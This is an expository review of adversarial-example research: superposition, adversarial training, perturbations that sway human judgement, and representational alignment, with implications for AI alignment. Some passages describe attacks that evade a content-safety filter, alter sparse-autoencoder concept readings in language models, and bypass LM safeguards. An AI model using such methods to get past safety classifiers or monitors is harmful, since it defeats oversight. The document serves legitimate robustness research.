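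If narrow layers force more superposition, deep, narrow networks should be easier to fool than shallow, wide ones of the same size and accuracy, but experiments have found the opposite. Xander Davies replied that two networks with the same features and the same number of neurons should have similar amounts of superposition, whatever their shape. That may be true of the whole network, but each narrow layer has to carry whatever the later layers need, so it packs more into each neuron. The finding seems to count somewhat against a simple link between superposition and vulnerability, although depth and width affect many other things.

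Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis went beyond correlation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Their toy networks compress 100 features into 20 dimensions, and they intervened in both directions:

- They increased superposition by making features rarer, and vulnerability rose. The exception was a dip where networks stored features in opposite pairs. Two such features share one line but point in opposite directions, so activating one pushes the other below zero, where the network ignores it.
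- They increased robustness through adversarial training, and features per dimension fell, while average interference roughly halved.

The second intervention only partly addresses the confounder. The data had the same 100 features for both kinds of network, but the robust networks stored fewer of them.

Stevinson and colleagues designed a toy task in which anyone can compute the right answer even after an attack. Each class has its own input numbers, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. They derived the best attack for moving the network's answer from class $j$ to class $k$:

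$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_k - w_j).$$

Here $W_e$ maps the inputs into the narrow layer, and $w_j$ is the direction in that layer that determines the score for class $j$. The attack changes every input, including those that belong to neither class, in proportion to the input's overlap with the difference between the two classes' directions. Attacks found by following the gradient closely matched this prediction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. Random changes had a similarity of about 0.

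When the narrow layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the class directions settled at right angles to each other and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. Any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct one. Shi and colleagues point out that the extra dimensions add capacity as well as removing overlap.

Another control seems more informative about the confounder. Stevinson and colleagues forced one class's direction to stay at right angles to all the others, while the others still overlapped with each other. Attacks between the other classes then left that class's inputs unchanged. An attacker could still have changed those inputs, but doing so would not have helped without overlap.

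The toy networks also show how attacks can transfer from one network to another. The best attack depends only on the overlaps between feature directions, so it works on any network that arranges its features in the same way. When the input features were independent, each network learned a different arrangement, and few attacks transferred. Coupling the features in pairs raised the transfer rate to 33%. When a fixed pattern governed which classes' features occurred together, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements, and almost all attacks transferred. An independent replication found the same trends, with somewhat different numbers.

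### Larger networks

To test the idea on real images, Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer just before the final scores of a vision transformer. They measured how strongly each successful attack pushed the image towards each class, and compared this with what the overlaps between class directions would predict. They left out the original and target classes because including them would have inflated the agreement. The results for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 were as follows.

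| Dimensions in the narrow layer | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Average overlap between classes | Correlation between predicted and actual push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.7% | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 79.0% | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.4% | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.3% | 0.12 | 0.16 |

In one example, an attack that made the network mistake a truck for a car also pushed the picture towards "ship" and away from "horse", as expected from the overlaps between features.

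The prediction works well only when the layer is very narrow, and the narrowest networks are poor classifiers. Vulnerability also remains when the overlap disappears. Shi and colleagues note that the transformers' adversarial robustness stayed low and roughly flat. Interference in the final layer therefore can't be the main reason the wider networks are vulnerable, though interference in earlier layers could be.

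Something similar can happen in networks without a narrow layer. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, reduces the number of dimensions a network effectively uses. As stronger penalties reduced this number from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. They expect attacks to exploit whichever weakness requires the smallest change.

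In a full-sized image classifier, nobody knows the true features, so the evidence is less direct. Gorton and Lewis studied versions of ResNet18 using sparse autoencoders. These are auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few active features from a long learned list. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained networks more accurately, as one would expect if those networks had less superposition. Attacked images also activated more features. In the last stage, the average rose from 126 on clean images to 351 under a strong attack, though only to 128 under a one-step attack. (Gorton and Lewis later corrected a plotting error that had exaggerated these differences.)

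They could think of no other explanation for the better reconstruction, but adversarially trained networks may ignore fine detail and so have simpler activations. Attacked images might also activate extra features just because they are unusual.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found a more complicated pattern. They also used sparse autoencoders, but estimated an effective number of features,

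$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big),$$

where $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total activation. If all features have equal shares, $F$ is simply their number, and features that are rarely active add little to it. If adversarial training works by reducing superposition, it should lower $F$.

$F$ usually fell on ten-class problems, by up to 60%, but rose on two-class problems, to as much as double. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number of effective features fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deepest layers. Bereska and colleagues suggest that networks with spare capacity add features for defence, while networks without it have to drop some.

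This contradicts the claim that robustness always requires less superposition. It is weaker evidence against interference as a cause of vulnerability, because interference depends on how features are arranged as well as how many there are. A network with spare capacity might add features that barely interfere with the important ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that it is still unclear how common this mechanism is in deep networks and whether it is necessary.

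### A correct concept with a corrupted reading

Ilyas and colleagues argue that an attack that makes a network classify a cat as a dog adds a pattern that really does correlate with dogs in the data. If interference is responsible instead, the network may have a good dog feature, which the attack activates through overlapping features for, say, grass, metal and stripes. Whether a feature is fragile would then depend on which other features overlap with it, so the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another.

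Networks trained separately can share this weakness, because which features overlap depends partly on which ones occur together in the data. The bugs that Nakkiran constructed, by contrast, hardly transferred at all. Gorton and Lewis suggest that interference could also explain the mislabelled-image experiment, if perturbations consist of interfering combinations of useful features, but they did not test the idea.

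Suppose a language model has a feature for honesty that correctly ranks every statement in its training data. The feature's direction will probably overlap slightly with the directions for thousands of topics, names and writing styles, and some odd mixture of these could make a lie score as honest. Training on more examples of honest and dishonest statements might not help much, because the concept is already right. Rearranging the features or giving the model more dimensions would make more sense.

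A model that had learned to track a confident tone instead of honesty would misjudge ordinary falsehoods that are stated confidently. Interference would instead cause errors on mixtures of features with no obvious theme. Such mixtures would be rare in normal use, but a search for inputs that produce high honesty readings could find them.

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) describe connections that exist only because features overlap as essentially noise, which doesn't improve the model's performance and may reduce it. They think this noise probably matters much less for alignment than the real connections do, but they stress that their confidence is low. Their view seems reasonable for a model's behaviour on ordinary inputs. It is harder to defend if a training process, or the model's own planning, searches for inputs that produce high readings, because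 search turns many small overlaps into one large error.

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, changed one token, roughly a word, in short texts to alter which features a sparse autoencoder detected in a language model's activations. In their main results, only 20 to 30% of the most active features stayed the same, and they could switch off about 90% of the individual features they selected. Yet simple probes on the model's activations could still detect concepts such as harmfulness and positive sentiment. The share of harmful prompts that the probes missed rose by at most 2.3 percentage points across three models.

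This resembles a correct concept with a corrupted reading, but the corrupted reading comes from the autoencoder, which is not part of the model. The model's later layers may read the concept quite differently. The attack also targeted the autoencoder, so the probes' success does not show that the concept would survive an attack aimed at the concept itself. The autoencoder's readings were unstable even without an attack, since replacing one word with a synonym changed about 30% of the most active features.

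Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that attacks on language models' safeguards succeed less often when the activations pass through a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder might remove interference, but it might equally remove other signals that the attacks depend on. To test directly whether interference affects honesty, researchers would have to find false statements that a model's own later layers treat as honest. They would then reduce the overlap between honesty and the interfering features, without changing the model's capacity, and check whether the model judges the statements correctly.

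## Image classifiers trained against attacks, and how closely they match human sight

Adversarial training is the dominant defence for image classifiers, and developers can use it whether fragile features or interference make a classifier easy to fool. It also lets researchers test what robust networks have learned. If a network must use the same features as people to resist attacks, then changes that still fool it should tend to affect people too.

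### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training looks for weights $\theta$ that give a low average loss after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every picture:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the developer solves the outer minimization. On CIFAR-10, the attacker can usually change each pixel value by at most $\varepsilon = 8/255$.

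Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, start from a random perturbation within the budget and repeat the following step ten times, with a step size $\alpha$ of 2/255:

$$\delta^{t} = \mathrm{proj}\Big(\delta^{t-1} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{t-1}),\, y)\big)\Big).$$

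Each attack step moves every pixel value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss. If a pixel's total change exceeds the budget, the projection reduces it to the limit, so a change that has grown from +7/255 to +9/255 is cut back to +8/255. After the attack steps, training adjusts the weights to do better on the perturbed picture. With ten attack steps, each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

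Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images, because it pushes the network to stop using features that are useful but non-robust.

Third, training against attacks takes more parameters and much more data, because the network has to give the right answer throughout a small region around each picture. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 500 million samples, most of them synthetic pictures, although CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures. They used several hundred training runs to estimate how robustness grows with network size, data and picture quality. They predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90% even with unlimited good data. Their best network took a little over $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, and reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time.

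### The best robust accuracy so far

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that scores networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Bartoldson and colleagues' network still ranked first on CIFAR-10 in April 2026, two years after its release. The table compares it with some other networks. The ImageNet figures come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a study of how much robustness reduces accuracy.

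| Dataset and budget | Network | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best entry | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Best entry | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Best entry | 78.80% | 62.12% |

Scale also improves robustness on ImageNet. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang (2024) trained a billion-parameter model on a billion images, and it reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack.

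Bunzel found that robust networks averaged 4 to 14 points lower in ordinary accuracy than ordinary networks of exactly the same design, depending on the benchmark. In the table, the gap on CIFAR-10 is only about one point, but the best robust network is much larger than the ordinary one and was trained on far more data. The best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10.

Measured accuracy under attack is an upper bound on a classifier's true robustness, because a better attack may exist. One CIFAR-10 entry scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but fell to 73.10% when evaluators adapted the attack to its defence. The scores also apply only to the stated limit on how much an attack may change the image. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, describes a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. In the worst case across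 all of these, the models did worse than random guessing.

Some of the remaining errors may not be real mistakes, because the attacks changed what the pictures show. Attacks fooled Bartoldson and colleagues' best network on 2,629 CIFAR-10 test pictures. Three members of the team tried to classify the attacked versions and got about 64% right. If people would have got every other picture right, human accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be about 90%, close to the predicted ceiling for networks. The team judged that 727 of the pictures no longer fitted their original labels. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer.

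Only three insiders looked at the pictures, which were tiny and blurry, so the match between the two ceilings may be partly luck. Still, if a picture of a horse has been altered so that most people see a cat, a network that answers "cat" has arguably made no mistake.

### Perturbations that change human judgements

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested this effect on a larger scale, with 119 people recruited online. They used four versions of the network ResNet-50, one with ordinary training and three with adversarial training at budgets of 1, 3 and 10, measured as overall distance.

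The pictures in Gaziv and colleagues' experiment have 150,528 pixel values between 0 and 1, so the Euclidean distance between two pictures is at most 388. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. The experiment concentrated on attacks that moved a picture by at most 30, because the researchers estimated that random noise of that size does not affect what people recognise. A change of 30 spread evenly over a picture alters each pixel value by about 20 of the 255 brightness steps. Changes of this size are often visible, and they are ten times as large as those used to train the middle network.

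Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen and then nine buttons for categories such as dog, bird and crab. Participants could take as long as they liked to choose.

With the network trained at a budget of 3, untargeted perturbations of size 30 led people to choose a category other than the original about 90% of the time. Targeted perturbations led them to choose the attacker's category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. The network trained at a budget of 10 was about as effective with targeted perturbations but needed larger untargeted ones to change people's answers. The network trained at a budget of 1 was less effective. Showing the pictures for anywhere from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the effect does not depend on a very brief glimpse.

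Perturbations from the ordinary network barely disrupted people's answers and did not push them toward the target category. Mixing in part of a real photograph from that category, within the same limit on changes to the image, also had no effect. The robust network therefore finds a much more efficient way to make people see a dog, for example, than mixing in part of a dog photograph.

The targeted result is the better evidence for shared features. An attack could stop people from recognising a cat just by covering it with clutter, but clutter would not make them choose the attacker's target, "crab". The image has 150,528 dimensions, and a change of this size in nearly any direction would not affect human judgement. The attacker found directions that do affect it by using only the network's responses, which would be very unlikely if the network and people relied on unrelated features.

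The same method can also help people classify difficult pictures. *L-WISE* (2024) did this by using small perturbations from a robust network to strengthen the correct category. The paper leaves open whether such changes bring out features already in the picture or add new ones.

Adversarial training could produce this overlap by removing features that a small change can reverse. The remaining features, such as the outline of a beak, take a larger, more organised change to alter. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) describes evidence that robust networks tend to have gradients that look meaningful to people, and that training a network to have such gradients can make it more robust.

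The experiment also shows that some perturbations of size 30 disrupt human sight, although random ones of that size do not. Perturbations had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as much as they disrupted a second robust network, but this probably understates human sensitivity. Gaziv and colleagues could not compute gradients for a person, as an attacker can for a network, so they had to search for perturbations using a network that only approximates human vision.

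The corresponding worry for learned values is that heavy optimisation against a robust model of human approval could produce results that also sway the people checking them. Agreement between the model and those people would then be weaker evidence that both are right.

### The set of inputs a network accepts

Gaziv and colleagues looked mostly at small changes to photographs. In Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, the subject is every possible picture that a network would confidently call a cat. They name this set the network's perceptual manifold for cats. For class $c$ and pictures with $D$ pixel values, it is

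$$\{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\},$$

where $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability the network gives to the class.

To draw a sample from the set, the researchers fill a picture with random noise and follow the gradient that raises the probability of "cat". They keep every pixel value between 0 and 1 and stop when the probability passes 0.9. They repeat this up to a million times and measure the dimension of the collection in two ways.

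The participation ratio counts the directions in which the samples vary substantially. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th principal direction, then

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

Twenty directions with equal variance give 20. Two directions with variances of 9 and 1 give 100/82, or about 1.2, because 90% of the variance lies along one of them.

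The other measure uses each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour divided by its distance to its nearest. In a set of dimension $d$, this ratio exceeds $\mu$ with probability $\mu^{-d}$, so a ratio above 1.1 should occur about 15% of the time in 20 dimensions and practically never in 500. With too few samples, this method underestimates high dimensions, so its results for networks are lower bounds.

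For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. The neighbour method gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so there are exponentially many inputs that the network confidently classifies as a cat but people would not. Salvatore and colleagues call this mismatch exponential misalignment.

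They found the same with CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions and scores each match by a similarity of at most 1. The set contained every picture with a similarity of at least 0.6 to a phrase such as "a photo of a bedroom". Its participation ratio was over 135,000, against about 20 for photographs of such scenes. A prompt of meaningless letters gave a statistically indistinguishable result, and the samples for both kinds of prompt looked like noise to people.

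The CLIP threshold of 0.6 is oddly high, though. Ordinary photographs typically score only about 0.3 on a vague matching phrase, and white noise scores about 0.25, so the threshold excludes nearly every photograph of a real bedroom. The experiment shows that extreme scores can be meaningless, but it provides little evidence about how CLIP ranks the pictures people give it.

### From dimension to distance

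Salvatore and colleagues use a toy model to explain why a high-dimensional set should make a network easy to attack. They replace the set with a solid ellipsoid of dimension $d$, placed at random in the space of pictures. The expected squared distance from a random picture to the ellipsoid is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\Big\{0,\; \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}} - R\Big\}^2,$$

where $R$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, and the second covers any remaining distance within its own directions.

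Their simulation draws the radii evenly from 6 to 30, which makes $R$ about 19.3. With $D = 3072$ and $d = 20$, the first term is 3052/6 and the second is zero, so the squared distance is about 509. Two random pictures are hardly further apart, at 512. With $d = 3060$, the first term falls to 2, the second is $(22.6 - 19.3)^2$, or about 11, and the total is about 13. (Salvatore and colleagues give about 50 for the full-dimensional case, which does not fit the radii they state, but the drop is large either way.)

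A squared distance of 13 is a distance of 3.6. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 per pixel value allows an overall distance of at most 1.74, so by the toy model's estimate, an attacker can't quite reach the set. But an attacker only needs to change the classifier's answer, which doesn't require 90% confidence in the new one.

To be close to everything, a set has to be wide as well as high-dimensional. An ellipsoid with all 3,072 dimensions but radii of 1 would be at a squared distance of about 468, almost as far away as the 20-dimensional one.

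### Eighteen networks

If the hypothesis is right, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional sets, and those sets should lie further from random noise. Salvatore and colleagues tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them adversarially trained, with accuracies under attack from zero to above 70%, and both predictions held. The squared distance from random noise rose from nearly zero for the highest-dimensional sets to about 600 for the lowest. Distances from real pictures of other classes were slightly shorter but followed the same pattern. On ImageNet, too, more robust networks had lower-dimensional sets.

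Even the most robust networks had an average participation ratio of about 250, compared with about 10 for photographs. Most of their samples still looked like noise, and the exceptions came from the classes with the lowest participation ratios. In a network with 71% accuracy under attack, the samples for horse, dog and deer were recognisable, with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. In a network with 43% accuracy under attack, no class had a participation ratio below about 1,400, and people could recognise none of the samples. The robust networks' samples also varied most in directions that were barely closer to those of photographs than chance would predict.

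Salvatore and colleagues argue that Ilyas and colleagues' account cannot explain these results, because robust networks accept a smaller set of images overall, in addition to ignoring particular non-robust features. The two accounts seem compatible, though. If a network stops responding to thousands of faint patterns, a tiny change to noise will no longer make it confidently classify the result as "cat", so the set will contain fewer noise-like pictures. The evidence is also correlational. Adversarial training could lower the set's dimension and raise robustness separately, and the study did not reduce the dimension directly to see whether robustness increased.

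### Noise compared with photographs

The most serious problem with the dimension figures is where the samples start. An ordinary network needs only a tiny change to call random noise a cat, and the search stops as soon as it succeeds, so the samples are still almost pure noise. Uniform noise with $D$ pixel values, measured with $N$ samples, has a participation ratio of about

$$\frac{D}{1 + D/N}.$$

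With a million samples, this comes to about 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and 131,000 for ImageNet, almost the same as the figures for the ordinary networks. Those figures therefore mostly reflect the starting noise.

The underlying finding, that almost any noise image lies very close to one the classifier confidently labels "cat", is still remarkable. But the two predictions are not independent. After a short search the samples are still noise and their dimension is high, and it falls as the search moves further and the samples pick up common structure. Distance and dimension would therefore be somewhat related even if dimension played no part in causing vulnerability.

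On the human side of the comparison, the set of pictures that people would call a cat is much larger than the set of cat photographs, because people also recognise cats in sketches, in cartoons and through heavy static. The 90% cut-off also creates a mismatch for robust networks. These networks typically give only 60 to 70% probability to test pictures they classify correctly, so the cut-off excludes many of the photographs that the samples are supposed to resemble.

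A fairer comparison would start from noise and search for pictures that people accept. Gaziv and colleagues did something close to this. They applied targeted perturbations of size 30 to uniform noise, and people chose the intended category 70% of the time. If the human concept were a randomly placed 20-dimensional ellipsoid, the formula would predict a distance of about 158 from a noise picture of that size. Human categories seem to reach much closer to noise than the dimension of photographs suggests.

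That result also has limits. Participants had to pick one of nine categories, so they could choose "frog" because of a faint resemblance, without being confident that they saw one. Gaziv and colleagues add that, for some categories, pictures made from noise were often unconvincing.

In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) avoided raw noise by searching with a picture generator trained on natural images. They looked for pictures that differed as much as possible from a reference picture at a chosen layer of a network, while the network's response to the category stayed nearly the same. When they maximised the difference in pixels, people recognised the robust network's pictures better than the ordinary network's. When they maximised it in deep layers, the robust network's pictures became much harder to recognise, while the ordinary network's became easier.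 Some of the mismatch between robust networks and people therefore remains even when the search doesn't start from noise.

### Agreement near photographs and far from them

The two main results are compatible because they concern different kinds of input. Small changes to a photograph that alter a robust network's classification often alter people's judgments too. The same kind of network also confidently classifies many inputs that are unlike any photograph and mean nothing to people. Gaziv and colleagues showed that a search guided by a robust network can find changes that affect people's judgments, which does not imply that people would recognize everything the network confidently classifies.

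The two studies also used different kinds of networks. Gaziv and colleagues mainly used networks trained with a limit on overall distance, and found that networks trained with a limit per pixel value had a significantly weaker targeted effect on people. The 18 networks in the other study were trained with the per-pixel limit. This difference could explain part of the apparent conflict, and running both experiments on the same networks would show how much.

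Of the three diagnoses, a substitute standard best explains the ordinary classifier's fragile features, and adversarial training seems to replace part of that standard with one closer to people's. Confident answers on noise are harder to diagnose. The training pictures contain no noise and the classifier has no "none of these" option, so the data don't determine how it should respond. Interference between features could also produce these confident answers.

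Salvatore and colleagues see their result as a warning for AI alignment. A decade of work has not made classifiers behave well on all possible small images, and they think it may be even harder to get systems to follow human values on all possible text and images. They expect language models to have exponentially many meaningless inputs that produce any given output, but they did not measure this.

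## Whether human-like representations bring robustness or human values

Attacks on adversarially trained classifiers can also sway people, so training for robustness seems to make networks somewhat more human-like. The reverse effect would be more useful for alignment. A network that grouped and separated things as people do might resist attacks without special training, and might also learn human values more easily. So far, little evidence suggests that such a network would resist attacks. The evidence about learning values is more encouraging, but it comes from small experiments on ordinary inputs.

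### Measuring representational alignment

Representational alignment is the degree to which a model's internal similarities match those of people or brains. Researchers measure it with similarity judgements, neural recordings or patterns of error.

For similarity judgements, people rate how alike two pictures are, or say which of two pictures is closer to a third. The model's answers come from the distances between its activations. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) defines alignment as the share of three-way comparisons on which two observers agree, and also correlates the pairwise ratings.

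To compare a network with neural recordings, researchers show the same pictures to an animal and the network, and often test how well the network's activations predict the neurons' responses. The result can reflect differences that have nothing to do with recognising objects. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, avoid this problem by comparing how two classes are told apart, such as boats and cars. They find the direction in a monkey's neural responses that best separates the two classes, measure each picture's position along it, and do the same for the network. They then correlate the positions across pictures of the same class. A high correlation means that the boats that look most car-like in the monkey's neural responses also tend to look most car-like in the network's activations.

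Patterns of error show whether two observers get the same pictures wrong. The usual measure, Cohen's kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement that chance would produce. Qian and colleagues prove that a difference $d$ in accuracy limits it:

$$\kappa \le \frac{(1-d)^2}{1+d^2}.$$

If a person gets 90% right and a network 60%, kappa can't exceed 0.45, however similar their mistakes are. A low kappa may therefore just mean that the network is worse at the task.

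### Whether more human-like networks resist attacks

Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 image classifiers with over 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. ImageNet-A is a set of "natural adversarial examples", unaltered photographs that most ImageNet classifiers get wrong. By one of their measures, the five most human-like networks scored 60% on this set, the five closest to average scored 10%, and the five least human-like scored 31%. Nobody optimised the photographs against the network under test, so the result shows that human-like networks classify hard photographs more accurately, not that they resist an attacker.

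The dip in the middle matches a prediction that Sucholutsky and Griffiths had made for learning from few examples. Suppose a teacher describes a new object through three-way comparisons, and the student's own representation reverses a fraction $\epsilon$ of them. Each comparison then conveys

$$1 + \epsilon \log_2 \epsilon + (1-\epsilon)\log_2(1-\epsilon)$$

bits. This is about 0.53 bits if $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and zero if it is 0.5. At 0.9 it is 0.53 again, because a student who knows that most comparisons come out reversed can flip them back. The theory puts the low point at 50% disagreement, though, while the experiment measured distance from the average network, and the two need not coincide.

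In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) ran optimised attacks on 118 networks with scores on 106 benchmarks from Brain-Score, a public library for comparing networks with biological vision. They used AutoAttack at budgets of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255. They chose budgets well below the usual 4/255 for ImageNet so that the networks would differ in robustness instead of all falling to zero accuracy.

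| Average score | Most variance in robustness explained | Budgets with a significant correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Match to neural recordings | 13% | All three |
| Match to human behaviour | 7.1% | Smallest only |
| Engineering tasks, such as distorted pictures | 27% | Two smallest |

Even the 13% corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.36. Many of the behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robustness at the two larger budgets.

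Some individual benchmarks were much better predictors. The best included those measuring how well a network matches neurons' responses to textures in early visual cortex, and tests on pictures whose shape suggests one object and whose texture suggests another. Hoak and colleagues at one point describe the relevant trait as a preference for texture over shape, but the scores they list for these conflicting pictures rise when a network classifies by shape. With 106 benchmarks and three budgets, a few strong correlations could arise by chance, although chance would not explain why they cluster around shape and texture.

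People also rely mostly on shape, so human-likeness and robustness do go together in this one respect. But robustness may be what produces the preference for shape. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, cite evidence that robust networks rely on shape more than ordinary ones do.

Hoak and colleagues also had to drop seven networks whose first stage imitates the brain's primary visual cortex, because AutoAttack could not run on them. They suspect earlier reports overstated these networks' robustness, since the design may only hide the gradients that attacks need.

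### Whether robust networks are closer to brains and people

Qian and colleagues used recordings of 100 neurons in the higher visual areas of each of two macaques, made while the animals viewed 3,200 pictures. The correlation between the two monkeys was 0.57. The monkeys' correlation with networks averaged 0.29 for 43 ordinary ImageNet networks and 0.27 for nine adversarially trained ones. The adversarially trained networks correlated at 0.69 with one another, despite their different designs. Training against attacks seems to push networks towards a common solution that is no closer to the monkeys' than that of ordinary networks. However, two animals are a small sample, and the objects in the pictures, such as cars and tables, may mean less to a monkey than to a person.

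By another measure, adversarial training does make representations more human-like. People's visual systems represent successive frames of a natural video along a straighter path than the raw pixels follow. Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, found straighter paths in adversarially trained classifiers than in ordinary ones. Training networks to withstand other disturbances, such as noise and blur, did not have this effect.

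In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that two robust classifiers confidently labeled differently, for example as a lion and a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers predicted people's choices only 48.6 to 51.3% of the time on the pictures made to make it disagree with another classifier, while the majority choice of other people predicted them at least 85% of the time.

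The method largely guarantees the first of these figures. The two classifiers always give opposite answers and people must pick one, so exactly one classifier agrees with them each time and the average has to be about 50%. The comparison shows only that none of the four did clearly better than the others. Reznik and colleagues' test of 17 other robust classifiers, which had played no part in making the pictures, is more informative. It shows that robust networks share something with people, but much less than people share with each other. These classifiers agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

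### Training on human similarity judgements

In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when networks are deliberately made more human-like, which correlations across existing networks cannot show. They fitted a "teacher" network to human judgements about which of three pictures is the odd one out, used it to label many more sets of three, and fine-tuned other networks on those labels. Before fine-tuning, one network placed lizards near plants and fruit with similar colours and textures; afterwards, it placed them closer to other animals. Accuracy on ImageNet-A rose by up to 9.5 percentage points, but this again measures performance on hard photographs.

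Croce and colleagues' results let us separate the effect of human judgements from that of adversarial training. They tested how well versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, predict which of two pictures people would find more similar to a reference picture. The attacker could change each pixel value of the reference by at most 4/255. All four versions in the table have the same network design.

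| Adversarial training | Fine-tuning on human similarity judgements | Agreement with people | Agreement under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 87.2% | 0.0% |
| No | Yes | 95.4% | 0.0% |
| Yes | No | 92.3% | 81.9% |
| Yes | Yes | 95.0% | 87.2% |

Training on human judgements alone improved agreement with people on ordinary pictures but did not improve robustness. Adversarial training, which used only ImageNet's class labels, improved both. Croce and colleagues suggest that it suppresses non-robust features, which carry little of the meaning that people respond to. These experiments fine-tuned existing networks, so training from the start on far more judgements might work better. Qian and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which training networks to match recordings from macaque visual cortex made them more robust, so richer data about brains may help where similarity judgements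 do not.

The same weakness affects a simple safeguard. Croce and colleagues classified pictures as safe or sexually explicit by finding the most similar picture in a labelled collection. When they measured similarity with DreamSim, which is fine-tuned on human judgements, the method caught 95.6% of explicit pictures, but only 5.4% after an attack with a budget of 8/255. With an adversarially trained CLIP that had no such fine-tuning, it caught 92.2% before the attack and 75.0% after it.

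### Why shared concepts might have to come first

In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) argue that a machine cannot work out what people value without knowing the concepts they use. They study inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer infers someone's goals from their behaviour.

Their example is Alice, who wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building, and she doesn't realise the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows it is unlocked will conclude that she prefers the restaurant.

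A standard method looks for the rewards $R$ that best explain a path $\zeta$, assuming that the person plans with the true map $T$. Rane and colleagues instead infer the rewards and the person's own simplified map $\tilde{T}$ together:

$$P(R, \tilde{T} \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R, \tilde{T})\,P(R, \tilde{T}).$$

In the simulation, a person who overlooked the shortcuts reached their preferred goal in only one of three mazes. The standard method inferred the wrong favourite goal with high confidence, while the joint method inferred the right one. Of 100 participants who saw the same paths, 70% answered correctly in this case, and 98 or 99% did in the easier ones. People's answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's and 0.76 with the standard method's, though each correlation is based on only four scenarios.

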